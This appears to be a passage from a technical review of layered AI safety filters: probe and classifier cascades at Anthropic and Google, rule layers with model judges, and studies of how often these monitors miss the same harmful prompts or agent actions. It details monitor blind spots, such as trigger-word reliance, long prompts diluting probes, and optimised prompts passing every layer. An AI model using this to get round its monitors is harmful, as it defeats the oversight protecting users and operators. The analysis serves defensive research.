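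If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Like a soft cascade in face detection, this method carries the first stage's score forward. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 combine to give 0.65, so the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have cleared. But if the probe's score is below its own threshold, the classifier never runs, so it can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe missed.

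Anthropic tried this system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's decisions without enforcing them. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the next stage, and the system would have refused about 50. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%.

The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 attempts by human testers to obtain dangerous information. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that setting, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and almost as few as Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same test set, which inflates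 the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

They did not report how many attacks both stages missed, but they found that the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores had with each other. A rank correlation compares how two detectors order all the attacks, so it doesn't show how often both scores fall below their thresholds. The probe and the classifiers shared much of their training data, and the probe in this test learned from labels produced by another Anthropic classifier, so a mistake in those labels could affect both stages.

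The testers' results in the table measure how often attempts uncovered a high-risk vulnerability, which is different from a miss rate. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The final design had the lowest rate, but one discovery in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

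### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The probes are the first stage, and the second is a model judge, a Gemini model prompted to classify the request.

The cascade has two thresholds, a lower one τ₁ and an upper one τ₂:

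- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, clear the prompt
- if it is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt
- otherwise, use the judge's verdict

The judge sees only prompts that score between the probe's two thresholds, so it can't correct the probe's confident errors, whether those are harmful prompts let through or harmless ones blocked. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the judge and uses more compute.

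Google trained its probes mainly on short prompts, which was a problem because Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The weights depend on the tokens, so the probe can learn which ones matter.

Each probe's threshold was set to minimise a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. False alarms weigh more because attacks are rare and ordinary users would notice wrongful refusals.

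| Test set | Flash as judge | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False-alarm rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless short security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Harmless security conversations | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
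| Long attacks | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Automatically generated attacks | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The simple averaging probe missed almost every long attack, which is consistent with a long average diluting a short harmful passage. Another probe without the window design missed 88% of long attacks after training on short prompts. Adding long prompts to its training reduced the miss rate to 1.3%, but training then required 22 times the resources.

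The cascade had its lowest weighted error, below that of Flash or the probe alone, when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. A cheaper setting could match Flash's error at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best settings is uncertain.

The main results don't include how often Flash and the selected probe missed the same attack. Each missed 8.6% of the short attacks, and they could have shared anywhere from none to all of those misses. The results for each kind of attack narrow the possible range for the whole set. If the five kinds were equally common, the probe would miss 16.5% overall and Flash 11.5%. Assuming independence, multiplying these rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.9%. Multiplying within each kind and then averaging gives 2.7%, which is higher because both detectors do worst on the automatically generated attacks. Without assuming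 independence, the joint miss rate could be as high as 9.6%.

The probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge in the best cascade is the same model with a special prompt, so both stages may fail if that model misinterprets a request. But the table shows that they have different strengths, so they don't make all the same errors.

### Hand-written rules with a model judge

AgentTrust checks each action that an agent proposes, such as a command or a database query, before it runs. It can allow the action, allow it with a warning, send it to a human, or block it. A layer of 170 rules gives the first verdict. A model judge then examines actions that the rules would let through. The judge can only make the verdict stricter, and only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Yang had to set a higher threshold for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than for the Claude judges because GPT-5.5 flagged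 more ambiguous actions.

Yang tested the system on 630 actions, of which 344 should be blocked and 188 allowed. The rules alone missed 21 of the 344 (6.1%). A judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 18 of those, reducing the miss rate to 0.9%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 2.1%, and it could not have fallen because the judge cannot clear actions that the rules flag.

The last 3 misses were joint misses, so the judge's conditional miss rate was 3 in 21, or 14%. Comparing this with the judge's miss rate on all 344 actions at the same threshold would show whether it is high or low.

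An earlier version of AgentTrust shows why the confidence threshold may matter. It sent the judge every action that the rules had not blocked, and always took the stricter verdict. This OR rule reduced misses but raised the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. The newer version also has stronger judges, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the threshold.

The arrangement works only while the rules suit the traffic. On 189 realistic actions collected separately, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. The Sonnet judge alone missed 2.3% and raised no false alarms. Adding it to the rules would have kept all of the rules' false alarms, and combined systems got about 78% of verdicts right, compared with about 85% for the best judge alone. Yang therefore uses the judge's verdict when the traffic is unlike what the rules were written for,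 though an operator would first have to notice that the traffic had changed.

Yang argues that more rules could not close this gap. Some threats are lexical, meaning a fixed piece of text identifies them. Others are semantic, meaning a harmful action looks the same as a legitimate one and differs only in purpose or destination. Yang wrote extra rules for cloud computing and tested them on new cases. The extra rules raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 56% overall, and from 40% to 70% for cloud permissions and passwords. They made no difference in three categories where the verdict depends on intent, such as database queries. In those categories, a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 got 78% to 86% right.

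The 189 actions fall into eight categories, averaging about 24 each, so a change of zero is weaker evidence of a structural limit than Yang's claim suggests. The underlying argument does hold in the extreme case, where an engineer repairing a fault and a thief read a stored password with exactly the same command. Neither a rule nor a model judge that sees only the command can tell them apart. The judge has an advantage only if it also receives context, such as the user's original request. If that context is missing or misleading, the rules and the judge will miss the same action.

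AgentTrust can also turn a judge's verdicts into new rules. In simulated traffic, this reduced the share of actions sent to the judge from 50% to 44%. Such rules save money, but they mostly cover attacks that the judge already catches. To reduce joint misses, the designer would need rules for attacks that the judge misses.

### Do probes detect harm or wording?

A probe could reach high accuracy in testing without responding to harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes, each on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful collections. One probe missed every prompt in one of those collections and 98.8% in the other.

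To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues compared them with a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases. This classifier was right 84% to 100% of the time on familiar datasets, usually above 95%. The probes could therefore have succeeded by counting words too, though this doesn't prove that they did.

The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the model rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the prompts correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on trigger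 words and on the typical phrasing of instructions.

If a probe relies on the words that usually appear in harmful prompts, it could share many misses with a keyword rule, even though the probe reads activations and the rule reads text. Both would catch harmful prompts that contain those words, and harmful prompts without them would be a hard class that both miss. The two would also raise false alarms on the same harmless prompts, which is an advantage in an OR system. Wang and colleagues did not run keyword rules on the same prompts, so how much the errors overlap is unknown.

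Their probes were also simpler than those Anthropic and Google use, reading only the last token and, in the main tests, only the last layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro's best probe, which combines all tokens and layers, had a much smaller drop in performance on unfamiliar data. Its F1 score on a collection of toxic prompts was 84.5 after training on the same collection and 72.9 after training on a different one. Six separate guard models and moderation services scored between 47 and 71 on that collection, so new data is a problem for them too.

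### Larger models and matched examples

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to remove the shortcut from the training data. They built six datasets from matched pairs of examples that are almost identical except for the words that decide the label. In one pair, a request about printing twenty-pound notes becomes a request about printing stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing under one label and used them under the other label in later pairs, so that no single word would predict the label.

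They trained probes on 20 language models and measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmless example above a random harmful one. This probe error is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for perfect ranking. With a million labelled examples, it fell steadily with the size of the model:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For the Qwen2.5 family of models and the task of recognising false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model's size reduced the error by about 14%. The measured error was 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, and 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion.

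With fewer labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here D is the number of labels, and B was 3,400 for these models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. Larger models need fewer labels. The smallest model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best result, and the largest needed 240. The same pattern held for four other model families and for the other five tasks, with different constants.

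These results suggest, but do not establish, that the weakness Wang and colleagues found comes partly from training data and model size. Wu and Wei tested each probe on examples of the same kind as its training data, so they did not measure how much worse it performs on unfamiliar prompts. They also averaged error over every possible threshold, while a production filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic uses a very strict one. Two probes with the same average error can have quite different miss rates at that threshold.

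Matched pairs give one reason to expect less overlap between a probe and keyword rules. A rule that flags one example for a word both examples share also flags the other, so it can't separate them. A probe that ranks the pair correctly must be using information that the rule lacks, and that information may also help it catch harmful prompts the rule misses.

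## Do rules and model judges miss the same cases?

Two of Yang's model judges, Haiku and Opus, shared far more misses than the rules and Opus did. Yang's full results show how far this contrast holds for other judges and kinds of action. Several research groups have also measured how much language models' mistakes overlap in other tasks.

### An overlap measure that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that removes this effect. It applies to multiple-choice questions, where a language model gives each option a probability. The observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities:

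c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and m is the number of options in a question. The first term covers questions that both get right. The second covers those on which both choose the same wrong option, assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the m − 1 wrong options. Like Cohen's kappa, CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

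CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with full confidence, and each gets 10 wrong. They are both wrong on 6 questions and choose the same wrong option on 4 of those. They agree on 86 right answers and 4 wrong ones, or 90%, while independent models would agree on 81.3%, which gives a CAPA of 0.46. Cohen's kappa, calculated only from whether each answer was right, is 0.56, because it also counts the two questions with different wrong answers as agreement. The two measures are equal for filters that give a definite verdict of flag or clear, because such a filter can be wrong about a case in only one way.

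Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The overlap was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models with extra training in following instructions.

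They also had nine models judge other models' written answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge that checks an agent built on a similar model may therefore approve mistakes that both models make.

### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjustment for other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate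 models also agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

These percentages can't be used as joint miss rates, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, but all 15 failed on only 1.6% of the questions.

Two models can also look more alike than they are when a question has one very tempting wrong option, because models with little else in common will choose it. CAPA has this weakness too, because it assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by calculating a separate chance level for each question from other models' answers.

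### Panels of model judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The mean φ between the judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

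Kohli converts the mean correlation into a number of effective votes, using a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

where k is the number of judges. However many judges with the same mean φ join the panel, the result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Effective votes describe how much a panel's average varies by chance, so they are not interchangeable with multiplication-equivalent layers, which come from the joint miss rate.

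The errors of more recent models overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, to choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers, the judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but the mean correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety collection, their accuracy fell to 71%, and the correlation was 0.60.

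For five small open-weight models, the mean error correlation on the first 400 pairs was only 0.20. When Hossain and colleagues paired a small model with a leading one, it was 0.07. Unequal error rates cap this correlation, but at average error rates of 34% and 11% the cap is still about 0.5. Pairing models of different strength therefore made their errors much less correlated than pairing models from different companies did. The drawback is that the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs.

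### The test on 1,119 agent actions

These studies concern quizzes and comparisons of text, and none of them includes a rule layer. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions from three collections, of which 560 should be blocked. The author's own AgentTrust project produced all three:

| Collection | Actions | Should be blocked | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | Used to tune them |
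| Independent | 630 | 344 | Written later, but the team added rules for cases that the rules missed |
| External | 189 | 87 | Covers cloud computing and other areas that the rules do not target |

The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges saw each proposed action but not the description its writer had attached, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the action was harmful. When Yang showed these descriptions to a fifth judge, its misses on the external collection fell from 5 to none. The rule layer did check the descriptions, but hiding them changed only 2 of the 560 verdicts.

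Every layer could also send an action to a human, and Yang scored these escalations in two ways. Lenient scoring counts an escalation as a catch. The joint misses discussed earlier, 29 for Haiku and Opus and 7 for the rules and Opus, use this scoring. Strict scoring counts an escalation as a miss, because the layer did not stop the action itself. The next table uses strict scoring, and its predictions come from multiplying the two layers' miss rates.

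| Pair | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two judges** | | | |
| Haiku and Opus | 8 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 15 | 52 | 1.30 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 12 | 53 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7 | 31 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 27 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 11 | 32 | 1.44 |
| **Rules and one judge** | | | |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 | 1.88 |
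| Rules and Haiku | 11 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 2.03 |

The judge pairs had three to five times as many joint misses as independence would predict, with a median φ of 0.43, and all six showed significant dependence. The rule pairs had about as many as predicted, with a median φ of 0.01, and none showed significant dependence. Under lenient scoring the gap was narrower but still clear, with two judges worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers and the rules with one judge worth 1.80 to 2.13.

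False alarms followed a similar pattern, with one exception. On 246 harmless actions, four of the five judges each shared at most one of the rules' 17 false alarms. The fifth judge, built on a DeepSeek model, also raised 17 false alarms. It shared 6 with the rules, compared with about 1 expected by chance. All six were commands that resembled data theft or probing. Yang considers six cases too few to draw conclusions from.

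### Do judges from different vendors help?

Pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude model was worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. The difference in vendor may not explain the gain, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older archive with no record of the model version or settings, and that judge examined 90 actions at a time instead of 10.

Yang therefore ran the DeepSeek judge on two of the collections, one action at a time, and recorded the model version for every verdict. Pairing DeepSeek with each of the other four judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models. The pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth only 1.26 layers, while DeepSeek and the rules together were worth 1.83.

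The panel studies also suggest that adding a model from a second vendor gives little protection against joint misses. In Kohli's panel, the mean φ was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the three most strongly correlated pairs were all between models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.40 between three Google models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. A second vendor may still be useful for other reasons, such as keeping a filter running when one company's service fails.

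### Rules in an unfamiliar domain

A layer whose misses are independent of another layer's can still miss many of the same harmful actions. The rules alone missed 53% of the harmful actions in the external collection, so they would let through about half of what a judge misses even if the two layers' misses were independent.

Yang withdrew a conclusion for this reason. On the independent collection, the rules with one judge missed significantly fewer harmful actions than two judges in all 12 comparisons under strict scoring. On the external collection, this was true in only 1 of the 12 comparisons, and 9 changed direction. The first result depended partly on how well the rules suited the traffic, so it was weaker evidence of independence than it had seemed.

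The rules' miss rates of about 6% on each of the first two collections are lower than they would be on new cases, since the project tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after failures on the other. A language model wrote the cases in the external collection, and a human then labelled them without seeing the original labels. The project kept only cases where the two labels agreed, so this collection probably contains fewer borderline actions than real traffic.

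### Another team's test set

Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky computer commands from RedCode-Exec, another team's test set, to see whether the pattern held outside the project. Every layer missed most of the 558 commands that all three judges examined. The rules missed 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407.

On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, rule-judge pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. On the project's own collections, the rule-judge pairs had scored 0.86 to 1.10. The rules still overlapped with a judge less than two judges did with each other, but they were only about halfway to independence. Yang found that adjusting for the difficulty of the commands removed most of the rules' excess overlap. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this result when many cases are hard for every kind of detector.

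This test contained no harmless commands, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a platform filter prevented Haiku from judging 40 of the commands. It is also the only outside test of a result from a preprint whose sole author built the rules and supplied the three main collections.

### Why independence remains unproven

Under lenient scoring, all four pairs of the rules and a model judge failed Yang's equivalence test, not just the rules and Opus. Three of the pairs had too few joint misses to pass, whatever the estimated odds ratio. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02, outside the test's limits of 0.5 and 2.

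The rules and Sonnet came closest. Under strict scoring, their interval (0.51 to 1.59) fell within the limits, but the result was no longer significant after correction for testing four pairs. The rule pairs did better than the judge pairs in each of the three collections, but the confidence intervals mostly overlapped, so the difference is clear only when the collections are combined.

The pattern held when Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with the model versions fixed, although the judges' miss rates changed greatly. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions under lenient scoring, while the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main test. Under strict scoring, two judges were again worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

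The repeat was needed partly because the service had sometimes supplied the wrong model. In the main test, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of these, the only sign of the switch was a log entry recording which model had answered. The older version also handled a much larger share of the external collection than of the internal one, so any difference between the collections' results could partly reflect the difference between models.

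All of these results describe a fixed set of actions that nobody adapted to the filters, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted their prompts to the layered safeguards they tested.

### How much of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty?

To separate difficulty from other causes of overlap, such as shared training data, Yang scored each action's difficulty as the share of layers that missed it, excluding the two judges being compared. If difficulty were the only cause of overlap, the two judges' misses should be independent among actions of equal difficulty.

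The answer depended on which layers supplied the score:

| Layers used to score difficulty | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 54% | 62% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 32% | 48% |

Each percentage is the share of excess joint misses that difficulty explained. Adding the rules lowered the share because the rules' misses carry little information about which actions judges find hard. The true share could lie outside this range because a difficulty score based on two or three layers is crude.

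The panel studies attributed less to difficulty, but they measured it differently. Kohli sorted items by how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main data set, or 14% with finer groups. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by small models' errors, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between leading models on their 400 pairs. A question that people disagree about or a small model gets wrong may not be hard for a large model. So none of these methods can prove that the unexplained part comes from shared training, since it may instead reflect difficulty that the score failed to capture.

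Yang also tested whether two judges tended to miss the same actions because the commands were concealed or indirect. Such commands got past two judges at once less often than plain ones did, although there were very few joint misses of this kind.

### A better rule layer that caught nothing new

Vendors usually report a filter's accuracy when it works alone. Yang tested whether that figure predicts how much a layer adds to filters already in place. The four judges can form four groups of three, which missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 harmful actions under strict scoring. That makes 98 misses in total, counting an action once for each group that missed it. Yang then added one more layer to each group and counted how many of those misses it caught.

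| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Misses caught, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rule layer caught almost four times as many of the judges' joint misses.

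The second row shows that improving one layer can leave the whole system unchanged. The extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, from 78 to 62, but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all the newly caught actions were in the external collection, and all four judges had already caught all of those. An operator who compared only the two rule layers would have chosen the second, but the whole system would have caught no more harmful actions.

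The improvement made the rules look less independent of Sonnet, raising the φ between them from 0.18 to 0.27 on the external collection under lenient scoring. The number of joint misses stayed at 3, but the rules missed fewer cases that Sonnet caught. So a rise in φ after an update doesn't necessarily mean that more harm gets through.

This example shows that rules with a lower miss rate don't necessarily work better in combination with the judges. However, it tested one set of extra rules, which affected fewer than 20 harmful actions, almost all in one collection. Rules written specifically for the judges' misses could have a very different effect.

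### Does sending an action to a human count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. The other judges escalated between 2 and 17, and the rules escalated 3. The choice between lenient and strict scoring therefore affects GPT-5.5 far more than any other layer, and Yang reports that it reversed five conclusions:

| Finding | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
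|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, close to the others |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Misses of the three Claude judges that GPT-5.5 caught | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

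Some of these findings changed without reversing. The apparent advantage of using a second vendor shrank by about half, and the third finding became stronger. All the changes go in the same direction because lenient scoring always makes GPT-5.5 look better. Of the 21 Claude-judge misses that GPT-5.5 seemed to catch, it blocked 13 and referred the other 8 to a human.

Which scoring is right depends on who receives the escalations. If nobody reviews them and the actions go ahead, GPT-5.5 misses 55 of the 560 actions. If perfect reviewers examine all of them in time, it misses 8. In between,

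misses = 8 + 47 × share of escalated harmful actions that reviewers approve

If reviewers wrongly approve a tenth, about 13 harmful actions get through, a miss rate of 2.3%. Yang had no human reviewers to test, so the real share is unknown. It could be higher than the reviewers' usual miss rate, because actions a judge can't settle may also be hard for people.

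## Do the layers still differ when inputs are chosen to pass them?

The 560 harmful actions in Yang's study didn't change in response to the filters, but a person who wants a particular harmful answer from a language model can try another prompt if a filter stops the first. Researchers imitate this by testing safeguards with prompts optimised to get past them. Some layers that do well on ordinary prompts stop almost nothing in these tests.

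### Why an opponent changes the statistics

If attackers just send more of the hard cases, a defender who has a miss rate for each type of attack can recalculate the average miss rate. Searching for a prompt that works is a bigger problem, because the attacker discards every prompt that fails. The result then depends on how long the attacker takes to find one that all the layers miss.

Suppose two filters both miss 1% of the possible wordings of a harmful request. If an attacker tries 100 random wordings, at least one gets through 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the filters' misses overlapped less, so that both missed only 0.1% of wordings, at least one of 100 attempts would get through about 10% of the time, and it would take 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. Less overlap therefore gives the defender more time to notice the attempts, but it doesn't prevent an eventual miss. An attacker who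 learns from each failure would need fewer attempts.

A second layer helps most when an attacker who has passed the first must start again. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of the internet's root servers, if each server has a separate password, an attacker needs about N times as much work to guess the passwords for N servers as for one. A defect that all the servers share removes that advantage.

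Yang warns that a pair of layers that performs almost as well as two independent layers on a fixed set of actions may give no such protection against an attack aimed at the actions both layers miss.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed (August 2026, since revised) point out that "these two safeguards fail together" can mean three things.

**Request-level overlap** compares safeguards that researchers tested separately. For each safeguard, they look for prompts that get harmful answers to a list of requests. They then check whether the same requests succeeded against both safeguards, even though the prompts differed.

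**Prompt-level overlap** is how often two safeguards miss the same prompt. The equation that gives the joint miss rate from φ requires this quantity.

**The assembled miss rate** is the share of requests that succeed when researchers optimise prompts against the whole system, with every layer running.

Suppose researchers test two filters, A and B, on ten harmful requests. Testing A alone, they find prompts that pass it for requests 1 to 6. Testing B alone, they find different prompts that pass it for the same six requests. Each filter stops every prompt that passed the other. The researchers then test the two filters together and find new prompts that pass both for requests 1 and 2.

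| Quantity | Prompts used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request-level overlap | Separate prompts for A and B | Both fail on 6 of 10 requests |
| Prompt-level overlap | The 12 prompts that passed one filter | Both miss 0 of 12 prompts |
| Assembled miss rate | Prompts optimised against both filters | 2 of 10 requests succeed |

A designer would expect the pair to fail on 60% of requests if they had only the request-level result, and never to fail if they had only the prompt-level result. The assembled system can also do worse than the request-level result suggests, for example if one layer changes the text that the next layer receives.

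### Seven safeguards tested one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards, first on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and then on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is from the same year but refuses far more readily. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran each main test three times. A language model that took no part in the search graded whether each response was harmful.

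The next table gives the results for Vicuna. The last column covers 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark's creators wrote to match the harmful ones. A prompt counts as refused if a filter blocked it or the model itself declined to answer.

| Safeguard | How it works | Harmful requests that succeeded, main test | Harmful requests that succeeded, second test | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
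| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Flags odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
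| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the response | 3% | 19% | 26% |

In the main test, five of the seven safeguards made no detectable difference. Only the guard model reduced the success rate substantially.

Both defences looked much more effective on prompts that weren't optimised against them. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts optimised against it. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt in an older, fixed type of test, but none of those optimised against it.

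### What do two tests have in common when there is no safeguard?

Excluding the guard model, the 15 possible pairs of safeguards had request-level φ values between 0.49 and 0.65 on Vicuna. These values may not be strong evidence of shared blind spots, because repeated runs of the same test on the model with no safeguard were similarly correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the lists of successful requests from those runs and found correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.62.

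Those runs had no filters. Their results were correlated because some harmful requests are easier to get Vicuna to answer than others, not because filters shared blind spots. Two filters that were switched off would also have a request-level φ of about 0.62, so a pair's φ is evidence about the filters only if it is higher than that.

No pair was distinguishable from the baseline. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded it, but by 0.026 at most. The three baseline estimates differed by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide.

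The safeguards' failures are still correlated, since independence would give a φ of 0 rather than 0.62. With a success rate of 74%, this φ means that two runs both succeed on about 67% of requests, compared with 55% if they were independent. The experiment also can't rule out shared blind spots, because the intervals are wide enough to hide a considerable effect. It shows only that the overlap can be explained without assuming anything specific to particular pairs of safeguards.

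The six pairs that include the guard model had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't necessarily show that the safeguards miss different requests, because unequal miss rates also keep φ low. The guard model let through 3% of requests and the likelihood filter 72%. At those rates φ can't exceed about 0.11, and this pair reached that value, so nearly every request that succeeded against the guard model also succeeded against the filter.

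### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty?

Alotaibi and Ahmed scored each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded with no safeguard. Adjusting for this score reduced the mean φ of the 15 pairs of safeguards on Vicuna by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a model in which safeguards share only the difficulty of the requests, much as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. It predicted a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

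On Llama-2, the same adjustment reduced the mean φ by 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. The share due to difficulty therefore depends on the model being protected, and a designer can't assume the 71% applies to another system.

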